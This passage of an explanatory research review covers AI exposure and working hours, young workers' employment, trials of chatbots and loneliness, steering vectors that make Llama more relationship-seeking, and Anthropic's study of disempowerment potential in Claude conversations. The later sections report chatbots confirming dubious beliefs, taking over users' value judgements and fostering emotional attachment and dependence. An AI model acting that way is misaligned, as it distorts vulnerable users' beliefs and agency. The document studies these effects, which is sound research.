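| Long panel, between occupations: leisure | −1.65 | −1.55 |
| Long panel, within the same occupation over time: work | +0.90 | +1.15 |

The within-occupation estimate of 1.15 hours deserves more attention than it has had. Management analysts may work longer than barbers for many reasons unrelated to AI, and the between-occupation estimate of 2.25 hours can include the effects of any that the researchers did not control for. The within-occupation estimate measures how much an occupation's hours rose as its own exposure to AI rose, and it is about half as large.

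Other published figures match neither draft. Emory Business, a publication of Jiang's business school, reports that a person who "transitions to a job with high exposure to AI" works 3.5 hours longer. The survey includes each person only once, so it can't show what happens when someone changes jobs. The Noösphere's *Time Doesn’t Trickle Down Either* gives 3.4 extra hours of work and 3.7 fewer of leisure "between 2023 and 2024", but the diaries end in 2023. The February draft's introduction also mistakenly calls the 3.15 hours an increase in daily working time.

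The difference between 3.15 and 3.75 hours is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. The ChatGPT comparison uses about 8,100 diaries, and its t-statistic of 2.57 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 6.6 hours, which is consistent with either a modest or a drastic lengthening of the week.

### What people gave up

The estimates in the study by Jiang and colleagues don't support the claim, often made in summaries, that the lost leisure was mainly social. A University of Hong Kong summary attributes the loss to "socialization", and Emory Business mentions socialising and exercise. If the claim were right, it would connect longer hours directly to the worry that AI weakens people's ties to one another.

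Screen time hardly changed with exposure, so the lost leisure was time away from screens. Jiang and colleagues split that leisure into four kinds. The largest decline, about half an hour a week, was in eating, sleeping and personal care beyond the basic seven hours a day, but it is only weakly significant. Recreation such as relaxing, listening to music and travelling fell by about 15 minutes. Socialising fell by about 12 minutes, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sports, reading and hobbies combined didn't fall.

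The February draft described the loss as one of "solitary activities", which fits the numbers better. Time spent on civic activities, such as volunteering and going to church, however, rose slightly with AI exposure. Jiang and colleagues conclude that AI has not contributed to the long decline in community life that the political scientist Robert Putnam described in *Bowling Alone*. The more natural reading of the leisure results is that people slept and rested a little less.

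### Why the days might have grown longer

A tool that speeds up tasks could just as well shorten the day. To explain why it might not, Jiang and colleagues adapt a standard model of employment from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. An employer can't observe a worker's effort directly and pays partly by results, which depend on both effort and luck. In this version, the worker's effort is:

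effort = γ / [k(1 + krσ²)]

Here γ is how much an extra hour of effort produces, k is how quickly effort becomes unpleasant, r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the amount of luck in the measured results. Effort rises when the worker becomes more productive (higher γ) and when the employer can measure performance more accurately (lower σ²). A fuller version includes the worker's bargaining power, because the income effect limits hours only if the worker keeps a good share of the gains.

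Hours rose more with complementarity than with exposure in general, which supports the productivity explanation. Between occupations, a move from the 25th to the 75th percentile of complementarity was associated with 2.8 more hours of work a week. Hourly wages were also higher, by about 17% between occupations but only 2.3% within the same occupation over time. These higher wages count against the simpler explanation that AI makes workers worth less and they work longer to keep up their income. They also show that the University of Hong Kong summary goes too far in claiming that the extra hours came without higher pay.

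Jiang and colleagues used the pandemic to study monitoring in 65 occupations that people could do from home. They asked the language model how far AI surveillance tools could help employers direct, evaluate or discipline workers in each. After 2020, employees in the occupations most exposed to such tools worked about 2.2 hours more a week than those in the less exposed ones. Self-employed people, who have no boss to watch them, showed no such change. This comparison helps rule out a general shift in how people work from home, which should have affected the self-employed as well. But the scores are a model's judgement about job descriptions, not a record of whether any employer installed the software.

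The results on bargaining power are the most relevant to workers' agency. Where employers had many vacancies relative to their existing staff, and so had to compete for workers, the link between complementarity and longer hours was weaker by 2.9 hours, enough to eliminate it. A second measure, based on how few firms dominate hiring in an occupation and state, gave a much smaller and less certain difference of 0.75 hours. The vacancy result is what one would expect if many people don't want the extra hours and refuse them when they have the bargaining power to do so. The Berkeley study of one technology company left open whether workers could have gone back to the old pace without a penalty, and the vacancy result is indirect evidence on that question.

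Jiang and colleagues also examined reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers. Satisfaction fell as exposure rose, but by less than 0.03 points on a five-point scale.

The researchers doubt that fear of unemployment explains the longer days. In their data, people in exposed occupations complained no more about job security and were no more likely to leave their jobs involuntarily. Jiang sounds less certain in her interview with Emory Business, where she says that a new technology reshuffles the job market and people must "pedal extra hard" to keep their place. These views are compatible if workers compete for position without expecting to lose their jobs. But the data end before the technology layoffs of 2024 and 2025 and exclude that sector, so they are a poor guide to how anxious workers feel now.

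### Whether AI caused the extra hours

The main objection to exposure scores is that they don't measure how much workers actually use AI. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed US workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, asking which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they did and which of those they did with generative AI. Four widely used exposure scores explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations. Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than their scores predicted, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. Occupations where use was higher than predicted tended to give workers a lot of autonomy.

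Bick and colleagues did not test either of the scores used in the time-diary study, so those scores may be better or worse than the ones they tested. A poor score could make the estimate of hours too high or too low. If the errors were random, they would make the estimate too low by blurring the difference between exposed and unexposed jobs. But they probably aren't random, since anything that lengthened office hours in 2023 but not hours in shops or kitchens could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

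A rough calculation suggests that 3.75 hours a week is too large a difference to come from people using chatbots at work. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) cites surveys from August and November 2024 in which 26.4% of employed Americans had used generative AI on the job. Even if the share of users in 2023 was 25 percentage points higher in a job at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th, which is a generous assumption, each additional user would have had to work 15 more hours a week to produce an average difference of 3.75 hours. At the bottom of the confidence interval, 0.9 hours, each would have had to work 3.6 more hours, which is believable. The effect could also be larger if AI changed the hours of people who didn't use it, for instance because a colleague's faster work raised expectations for everyone. But this would have had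 to happen across the economy within about a year of ChatGPT's release.

Remote work is the most obvious rival explanation. Many offices were still changing their remote-work rules in 2022 and 2023, and Jiang and colleagues report that the most exposed occupations also tend to be ones people can do from home. Their fixed effects account for changes across a whole industry or state, but not for changes confined to one occupation within an industry, such as analysts. Working from home could also affect how people report their hours. Someone at home may report two hours of work, half an hour of laundry and two more hours of work, while the same person in an office reports an unbroken morning. The researchers found similar results when they counted commuting and socialising at work as working time, but that does not resolve this difference in reporting.

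The study also covers only one year on each side of ChatGPT's release. More years of earlier data would show whether hours in the exposed occupations were already rising faster than elsewhere, in which case the 2023 difference might continue an old trend. The effect appeared only in occupations where people had been working less than 45 hours a week. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that AI pushes people with manageable schedules closer to their limits. But only 925 diaries came from the long-hours group, so the study could easily have missed an effect there.

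The diaries therefore support a weaker claim than the headline number. Over two decades, working hours rose in occupations whose tasks overlapped more with new AI patents, by about an hour a week within the same occupation. It is uncertain whether generative AI has added to this increase. Diaries from 2024 onwards, when far more people had used the tools, would be a much better test, especially if linked to Bick and colleagues' measures of actual use.

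### Time saved at home

Outside paid work, by contrast, time on leisure sites rose steeply in households that adopted ChatGPT, while time on productive activities, including job search, education and ChatGPT itself, stayed the same. Blank and colleagues found this in records of internet browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. The records came from the data company Comscore, which collects them from people who agree to install tracking software in return for free programs or other incentives.

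People who adopt ChatGPT may differ from those who don't, and a household may adopt it just as its circumstances change. Blank and colleagues therefore used an instrument, something that affects whether a household adopts ChatGPT but should have no other effect on its later browsing. Their instrument was the household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households that already spent much of their time on sites whose functions a chatbot could later perform were more likely to adopt it. The researchers could then compare how browsing changed in households with more and less to gain from ChatGPT.

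By this method, adoption increased leisure browsing by about 150 log points, to roughly four and a half times its previous level. Leisure's share of browsing time rose by about 30 percentage points. People used ChatGPT mostly around productive activities, so the researchers infer that they finished their online chores faster and spent the saved time on entertainment. Their model implies that productive online tasks became 76% to 176% more efficient.

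These effects are so large that they are suspect, like the 3.75 hours. The instrument predicts adoption only modestly, since a household one standard deviation higher in exposure was 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. The method in effect scales up small differences in browsing between more and less exposed households, so it would also scale up a small flaw in the comparison. For example, members of a household who spent 2021 on college coursework and job applications might have graduated and found work by 2024, and they would then browse more for fun with or without ChatGPT. Blank and colleagues control for income, age, region and the general mix of sites, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

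Their data also leave out phones and everything people do offline, so a family that moved its video watching from a phone to a laptop would appear to have gained leisure. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the researchers discourage using the results to judge how people spend their unpaid hours overall.

The two studies could therefore both be right. A person could spend longer at the office and still get through the household paperwork faster. The time-diary study found no change in screen leisure among exposed workers, and the browsing study can't show whether its households include any. The two settings also differ in who has a claim on the time saved. When ChatGPT helps someone at home finish an insurance form in ten minutes instead of forty, no manager sees the free half hour and fills it with other work.

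In a US Census Bureau survey, about a third of those who had used AI at work in the past week said they completed tasks one to two hours faster (Stepler, 2026, *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*). Their working week could still get longer if an employer, a client or the worker fills the saved time with other work.

### An order to double output

Sometimes the employer decides this openly. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues followed 802 software developers whose company had issued a "2x" AI mandate. Their pull requests reached 2.09 times the earlier baseline. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally checks before it is added.

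On that measure the company got the doubling it wanted, but someone also has to review every extra pull request. If the developers review one another's code and check each change as carefully as before, the time they spend reviewing also more than doubles, unless AI speeds up reviewing as much as it speeds up writing. Without that speedup, reviewers can keep up only by working longer, reading less closely, or letting software do more of the checking. The last two make it less likely that any human understands the code the company runs on.

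The figure of 2.09 doesn't show that the developers produced twice as much value. When managers set a numerical goal, people find ways to meet it, and a developer can easily split one change into two. Pull request counts also don't directly measure hours worked. A developer who doubled her count by working evenings would have the same score as one who used better tools and went home at five.

For agency, the mandate to double output matters more than the number, because a developer under that mandate can't quietly choose to keep the old pace. Employees at the company the Berkeley researchers studied could ignore the AI tools, at least formally. The mandate is the closest example in this evidence of an employer ordering more intense work.

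### Young workers in exposed jobs

While some people work more, others may not be getting work at all, and the best-known evidence for this concerns the youngest workers. In an August 2026 update of their research, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen report a 19% employment gap for people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The update's title begins with "No Widespread Displacement", so they are not describing a general collapse in employment.

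The 19% gap measures employment among these young people relative to their peers, so it doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. Suppose two groups of occupations each employ 100,000 young people at the start. If the exposed group stays at 100,000 while the other grows to about 123,000, employment in the exposed group is 19% lower, although nobody has been dismissed. The same gap would appear if the other group stayed at 100,000 and the exposed group shrank to 81,000, which would be much worse for the people concerned. The gap also doesn't show where the missing workers went. Some may be unemployed, but others may have stayed in education or taken jobs in less exposed occupations.

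Wu's September 2026 finding that graduate unemployment has not spiked doesn't contradict the gap, because the unemployment rate counts only people who have no job and are looking for one. A computer science graduate who wanted to be a programmer counts as employed whether they end up working in a shop or become a nurse and like it better. Wu's result makes it unlikely that AI has shut graduates out of work in large numbers, but many may still have settled for jobs they would not have chosen.

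Lambert and Schindler attribute the weakness in young people's employment to remote work instead of AI. Newcomers learn a good deal by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose senior staff work from home has less to offer a beginner and less to gain from hiring one. But the jobs that people can do from home are also mostly done on a computer, where AI can help. Jiang and colleagues found in their data that remote work and AI overlap most in the occupations ranked most exposed to AI. This overlap can make the effects of AI and remote work hard to tell apart in the evidence on both hours and jobs.

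Remote work spread in 2020 and ChatGPT arrived at the end of 2022, so a gap that was already widening in 2021 would favour Lambert and Schindler's explanation. Another test would compare jobs that people can do equally well from home but differ in how much of the work AI can do. If young accountants and young therapists who both work over video fared equally badly, AI would be an unlikely cause.

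Better measures of AI use would help here too. Bick and colleagues argue that estimates of how far each occupation relies on AI are probably inaccurate when they are based on chatbot logs, as in a 2026 paper by Brynjolfsson and co-authors and several others. A program that sorts conversations has the text but usually not the user's job. In one dataset, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fell under "edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. Lawyers and researchers also edit documents, but the program attributes much of their use to editors.

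Surveys of workers miss people who were never hired. If a firm uses AI to do the work of two assistants it would once have hired, the survey doesn't record those lost jobs. A score of what AI could do may therefore be more useful for measuring replacement than a record of what employees do with it. Employers' records of which tasks they gave to AI, and whom they would otherwise have hired, would be better than either.

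### Longer hours and fewer openings

AI could make people work longer hours while reducing the total amount of work in an economy. That total is the number of people employed multiplied by their average hours, and employment can fall while average hours rise.

A hypothetical team has eight experienced analysts and two juniors, each working 40 hours a week, for a total of 400 hours. AI takes over the juniors' first drafts. When the juniors move on, the company doesn't replace them, and each of the eight analysts spends two extra hours a week checking the AI's drafts. The team now works 336 hours a week, 16% less than before, but each remaining member works 5% more. A time-use survey would show longer hours and a count of entry-level jobs would show fewer of them, but the unemployment figures might not change, since nobody was laid off. Anthropic's interviews with its business customers, who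 described few layoffs but reduced hiring, fit this pattern.

Employers have ordinary reasons to prefer longer hours from existing staff to new hires. They have to recruit, train and insure a new employee before she produces much, while an existing employee on a fixed salary may work an extra hour for nothing. AI strengthens this preference if it helps experienced staff, who can recognise a bad draft, more than it helps beginners. Hiring fewer juniors now may leave too few experienced people to check drafts in ten years, but a single company can hope to hire people whom a competitor has trained.

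There is no proof that this happened. Jiang and colleagues looked for signs that employees were working longer because they had taken on the work of people who left, and found no relation between AI exposure and employment up to 2023. Hours therefore seem to have grown by then without a loss of jobs. The gap among young workers comes from later data and a different kind of comparison. The two trends may share a cause or be separate effects of AI, and remote work could account for part of each. Linking them would require following individual companies to see whether those that cut junior hiring are also those where the remaining staff work longer.

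Both effects can also fall on younger workers. Jiang and colleagues found that, within occupations, AI exposure lengthened younger workers' hours more than older workers', although the result is only weakly significant. A 2026 graduate might have a harder time getting a first job as an analyst and then work longer hours once she has it.

A smaller need for labour could lead to shorter hours instead of unemployment. In Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok compares 40% unemployment with a three-day working week. Both cut work by two-fifths, but the shorter week spreads the cut across all workers and keeps them employed. He isn't very worried, because Americans have already been through a change of this size. By his calculation, annual working hours have fallen by about 40% since 1870, from nearly 3,000 to about 1,800,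 without a matching rise in unemployment.

Tabarrok's history shows that the benign outcome is possible, but the decline in working hours took about 150 years and didn't happen by itself. Jiang, speaking to Emory Business, recalls that electric light at first allowed factory owners to keep people at work after dark, until legislation shortened the day. She expects something similar with AI and calls herself "cautiously optimistic". On this view, whether people get the time back depends on what they can win collectively, through legislation or negotiation with employers. That would be harder if labour's share of income fell and workers lost some political influence as a result. A legal limit on hours would also help overworked analysts more than graduates who can't get hired. It would create entry-level jobs only if employers hired people, rather than using more AI, to cover the hours their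 existing staff gave up.

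## The four-week trial of ChatGPT and loneliness

Time diaries showed almost no loss of socialising among Americans in jobs exposed to AI. Chatbots could weaken people's ties more directly, since a lonely person can talk to one instead of calling a friend. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 American adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They exchanged more than 300,000 messages with GPT-4o, which OpenAI supplied for the trial. At the end, the heaviest users were lonelier than the others and had less contact with people.

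That is the trial's best-known result, but it is a correlation. Participants were randomly assigned how to talk to ChatGPT and what to talk about, but they chose how long to talk.

### Three modes and three kinds of conversation

Some participants typed to ChatGPT, some spoke to it with a neutral voice, and some spoke to it with a more expressive, "engaging" voice. Within each mode, some participants received personal prompts, such as a request for help reflecting on what they were most grateful for. Others received impersonal prompts, such as whether remote work makes companies more productive, and the rest could talk about anything. These combinations made nine groups of about 109 people each.

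Fang and colleagues used questionnaires to measure four outcomes: loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. How lonely a person feels can change without a change in how much contact they have with family and friends, and vice versa. Emotional dependence is how much a person needs the chatbot for comfort, and problematic use covers habits that resemble addiction.

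Seven of the eleven authors work at the MIT Media Lab, and the other four work at OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT. They registered their plan before the trial, which makes it harder to report only the flattering results afterwards.

### Two versions of the results

The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effect of either mode or conversation type. The researchers' first account reported more findings. The table compares the revised paper with OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (March 2025), a summary that the two teams wrote together.

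| Comparison | March 2025 | Revised paper |
|---|---|---|
| Voice instead of text | Better well-being with brief use, worse with long daily use | No significant effect |
| Personal conversations | More loneliness, but less dependence and problematic use at moderate levels of use | No significant effect |
| Impersonal conversations | More emotional dependence, especially with heavy use | No significant effect |
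| More time with the chatbot, by choice | Worse outcomes | Worse outcomes, whatever the assigned condition |

The findings that disappeared were fragile from the start because the trial involved so many tests. Comparing two voices with text, and two kinds of guided conversation with free talk, on four outcomes takes 16 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of the 16 would look significant even if nothing had any effect, and further tests at different levels of use add more false positives.

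Several of these findings also depended on how long people talked. Suppose speaking aloud to a neutral voice is tiring, so only very lonely people keep it up for 20 minutes, while all sorts of people will type for that long. Long-session voice users would then be lonelier than long-session typists even if the voice harmed nobody. The paper's new title omits the word "randomized", which is fitting because its main positive finding doesn't come from the random assignment.

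The revised result doesn't prove that mode is irrelevant. When researchers compare two groups of n people, the smallest difference they have a four-in-five chance of detecting is roughly:

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

With about 327 people in each mode, the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect between modes is 0.22 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a small effect. Between any two of the nine groups, it is 0.38. Adjusting for people's starting scores would lower both figures. So an expressive voice is unlikely to do the average adult much more harm than text over a month, but the trial could easily have missed a slight difference.

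### Why heavy users might be lonelier

Longer chatbot use can be associated with loneliness even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. For example, 100 lonely participants might chat for ten minutes a day because they have more empty evenings, while 100 contented participants chat for five. After four weeks, the ten-minute users would be lonelier and see fewer friends than the five-minute users, just as before the trial.

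Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people who began equally lonely, but they can't remove it. A short questionnaire measures loneliness imprecisely, so two people with the same starting score may differ in ways that affect both how much they chat and their final score. People's circumstances can also change during the four weeks. Someone whose closest friend moves away in the second week may talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier by the fourth, without the chatbot having caused the loneliness.

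Daily use correlates with dependence and problematic use partly because of how those outcomes are defined. A person who finds it hard to stop using a chatbot will tend to use it a lot. Fang and colleagues also found more dependence and problematic use among people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it, and these people probably talk to it for longer too. OpenAI says that the findings on daily use are correlations.

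Repeated surveys of the same people can at least show which change tends to come first. The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 people for twelve months, according to 404 Media. The psychology news site PsyPost reported that in each survey, 26% to 30% of them had used chatbots socially.

People who felt emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and people who used them more felt more isolated four months later. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* quotes Dunn calling the first pattern intuitive and the second more surprising. If both hold up, the reverse explanation, that loneliness leads people to use chatbots, is correct but incomplete. On social connection, the other aspect of loneliness the study measured, people who felt less connected turned to chatbots, but using chatbots did not predict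 a significant loss of connection.

A third factor, such as depression, could still drive both isolation and chatbot use. These surveys weaken the case that breakups do so, because people who had been through one did not use chatbots more, even though they tended to feel less connected four months later. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

An experiment could avoid these problems by assigning the amount of use, for instance by paying some volunteers to stop at five minutes a day and others to continue for forty. But it would be less informative about people who keep chatting when they mean to stop, because forty minutes assigned by a researcher may feel like a chore.

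### Nobody went without ChatGPT

All nine groups used ChatGPT, so the trial compares ways of using it and can't show whether people would have been better or worse off without it. The groups would look alike whether ChatGPT made everyone lonelier or less lonely, as long as the effect was the same in every group.

Participants' average loneliness fell a little over the four weeks, and so did their contact with other people. The subtitle of *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, an article about the trial and its companion study, suggests that ChatGPT "may ease loneliness but increase dependence", but the fall in loneliness is poor evidence that ChatGPT helped. Loneliness varies with the season, people who join a study at a low point tend to recover anyway, and some people answer differently when they see the same questions again. Any of these could have produced the fall. The drop in social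 contact is equally poor evidence of harm, because a busy month at work would have the same effect.

Other researchers have run trials with a comparison group that had no chatbot. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial by Ruo-Ning Li, Dunn and colleagues with 296 first-semester university students. One group chatted daily with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed to behave like a caring friend. Another group texted with a first-year student they didn't know, and a third wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day.

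Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, but only those who had texted another student were less lonely two weeks later. These students were also the most likely to keep up the routine after the study ended.

The stranger, unlike a chatbot, could become a real friend. Two new students who text every day may start to meet for lunch and introduce each other to more people. The result therefore doesn't isolate the difference between human and artificial conversation, though the chance of a real friendship also matters to someone deciding how to spend an evening. With about 99 students in each group, the formula above gives a smallest detectable difference of 0.4 standard deviations, so Sam may have reduced loneliness a little without Li and colleagues detecting it.

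Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to a companion chatbot or a control group and also found no significant overall effect on their social health, loneliness or relationships. This is evidence against both a large harm and a large benefit. If chatbots displace friends, the chatbot group should have lost some contact with theirs, although a few weeks may be too short for a friendship to lapse.

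The most favourable trial involved people who were much lonelier. According to PsyPost, researchers randomly assigned 120 severely lonely college students in China to either use Replika, a companion chatbot, or receive standard support. The Replika group was less lonely after one, three and five months. Five months is far longer than the other trials lasted, and because assignment was random, ordinary recovery from a low point can't easily explain the gap between the groups.

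| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Effect of the chatbot on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 296 new students | Texting a student, or a daily journal entry | No reduction found after two weeks |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 people | A control group | No significant overall effect |
| Replika trial | 120 severely lonely students | Standard support | Lower at one, three and five months |

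The trials may disagree because their participants differed. A severely lonely student has much more room to improve than someone who is only mildly lonely. The Replika students also followed a detailed plan for regularly telling the chatbot about their feelings and using it for academic help. Some of the benefit may have come from the plan, which people who download the app on their own don't have.

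Timing probably explains part of the disagreement too. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in 2024 that people felt less lonely after short sessions with an AI companion. Someone who has just had a pleasant conversation is likely to answer most questions cheerfully, including questions about loneliness. Li and colleagues' result fits this, since Sam improved students' mood without reducing the loneliness they reported two weeks later. The psychologist Nicholas Epley offers a reason the relief might fade. He said in an August 2026 Fortune report that talking to a chatbot did not give people a sense of being known.

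ICT&health's *Social chatbots can alleviate loneliness and social anxiety* (2025) describes an encouraging study that was not a test of this kind. The 176 participants talked to the Korean chatbot Iruda 2.0 more than three times a week for four weeks and became less lonely. As in the ChatGPT trial, a fall in users' loneliness scores doesn't show that the chatbot helped unless similar people without it stayed as lonely as before.

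### A small group of emotional users

OpenAI's companion study, *Investigating affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*, looked at how people use ChatGPT when no researcher gives them a task. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over nearly 40 million interactions so that no person had to read them. They also surveyed 4,076 users and examined about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, each of whom was among the 1,000 users who sent the most voice messages on at least one day of the study.

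The vast majority of conversations contained no signs of empathy, affection or emotional support. Even among heavy voice users, only a small group expressed emotion in a large share of their conversations. This group was significantly more likely to agree with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend."

Emotional use can be rare among conversations and still be fairly common among people. If a woman asks ChatGPT for help with 50 spreadsheets and talks to it once about her divorce, she has used a chatbot for comfort, though only one of her 51 conversations was emotional. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that 33% of 2,028 UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most had turned to general-purpose systems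 such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used products designed for companionship.

Heavy emotional use is concentrated among a small share of users, so an average can miss effects on them. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% is right, a sample of 981 people who resembled ChatGPT's weekly users would include only one or two with signs of heightened emotional attachment. Even if a much larger group, 1% of participants, became lonelier by a full standard deviation, average loneliness would rise by only 0.01 standard deviations, about a twentieth of the smallest difference the trial could detect between modes. A trial of ordinary adults can provide reassuring evidence about people like them, but to learn about people at risk of dependence, researchers would have to recruit them deliberately, with safeguards.

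### Wanting more and enjoying less

Kirk and colleagues, who work mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also ran a trial of their own. They did not leave the chatbot's warmth to the developer. They used a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, and added more or less of it while the model wrote. In simplified form:

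steered activity = ordinary activity + λ × v

Here v is the direction for relationship-seeking behaviour, such as claiming feelings or showing interest in a lasting bond, and λ sets how strongly it is applied. At λ = +1 the model was as warm and sociable as the experiment allowed, at 0 it behaved normally, and at −1 it was cold and formal. The researchers applied this to Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model whose internals they could modify.

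The 2,028 adults talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The version, the topic (personal matters or UK policy) and whether the model could draw on earlier chats were all assigned at random. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered questions a month later. They roughly serve as a comparison group without a chatbot, although they did have one conversation and their answers come from a separate trial.

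Participants rated each conversation on 100-point scales. In the first session, they rated the warm versions about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of the warm versions fell and those of the cold ones rose. Participants rated the two kinds equally helpful throughout. Developers who train a model on people's first impressions would therefore overestimate how much users will enjoy its friendliness after a month.

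Participants with the warm versions, however, grew more attached. They were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points, and this sadness grew over the month. They also had stronger intentions to seek AI companionship in future. The feeling that the AI understood them declined by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the warm ones. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" becoming separate from "liking", a pattern psychologists also study in addiction. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

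This is the strongest evidence in these studies that a chatbot's design can affect dependence, because participants were randomly assigned chatbots that differed in warmth. But the effects are modest. The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and it occurred with the cold versions as well. Some of it may be what people feel when any daily routine ends. Sadness at losing the chatbot also doesn't establish a loss of agency, which would further require that people use it more than they would want to on reflection.

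Emotional conversations increased reliance by about 9 points compared with political ones, and the gap widened over the month. Reliance included acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. Some of this difference is expected, because a chat about a family quarrel produces more usable advice than one about tax policy. But the result suggests that people who seek comfort from a chatbot may also begin to defer to its judgement.

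### Newer models

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B both date from 2024, and many people now talk to much more capable systems. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 to see how relationship-seeking behaviour was changing. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 1 to 10, and scores rose by about 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 behaved like Llama with λ at 0.28, somewhat warmer than the unmodified version.

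In the trial, both appeal and attachment peaked at moderate warmth, and the most intense versions put people off. A typical 2025 model was therefore closer than unmodified Llama to the range where people became most attached. This evidence concerns how newer models behave, so their effects on users can only be inferred. The trend may not have continued. Lawsuits over the deaths of young users have given developers a strong reason to make their chatbots less clingy, and they can change a chatbot's manner in an update.

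Newer chatbots also tend to remember more about their users, which might deepen attachment. Giving the model access to earlier chats made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful Kirk and colleagues' participants found it, but four weeks of short conversations provide much less to remember than years of daily use.

The larger gap is that both the ChatGPT trial and the study by Kirk and colleagues included only adults. As many as 70% of US teenagers use AI companions, according to reports that Kirk and colleagues cite. Chatbots might affect a teenager who is still learning to make friends quite differently from an adult who already has some.

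## Signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Trials of chatbots show how people feel after weeks of use but reveal little about the conversations themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for signs that Claude might be distorting people's beliefs, values or actions, and found severe signs in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain wrote the paper at Anthropic, with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto.

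### What counts as disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions go against her values. They use "values" to mean lasting principles, not passing preferences.

The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. An AI assistant might lead her to believe the land is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. She might instead know the facts but, under pressure she doesn't notice, conclude that economic needs should override a forest she cares about. Or she might know the facts and what she values, but ask the AI to draft her public comment because she is short of time. If the comment misstates her position, her action doesn't express her values.

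A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential". They compare it to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls her prescriptions and much of what she understands about her illness, so he could easily mislead her, even if he never does. A conversation has this potential if Claude confirms a dubious belief, or if the user leaves a moral judgement or a value-laden decision to Claude.

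The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", which are not harmful in themselves but may make harm more likely. Vulnerability means being in distress, for example after a bereavement or during a mental health crisis. Attachment is a strong emotional bond with the AI, and dependency means struggling to get through the day without it. Authority projection means treating the AI as a superior, by writing "you know better than me" or, at the extreme, calling it "Master".

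### How common the signs were

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, a mild case might be failing to correct a mistaken statistic, and a severe one might be telling a user that he is right about a government plot. To protect privacy, no researcher read the conversations. Software grouped similar ones and summarized each group.

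The table gives Anthropic's rounded figures for the three kinds of potential and for the most common amplifying factor.

| Rating | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |

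Among the kinds of disempowerment potential, distorted actions were the most common at the mild level and the least common at the severe level. Few people let a chatbot make most of their decisions, though many ask one whether to send a message.

Rates varied widely by topic. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, although Anthropic's chart shows closer to 9.5%. The rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and close to zero for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The overall rates therefore depend heavily on how many people use Claude to write code. If coding conversations contributed almost no severe cases, an identical chatbot with no programmers among its users would have rates about two-thirds higher.

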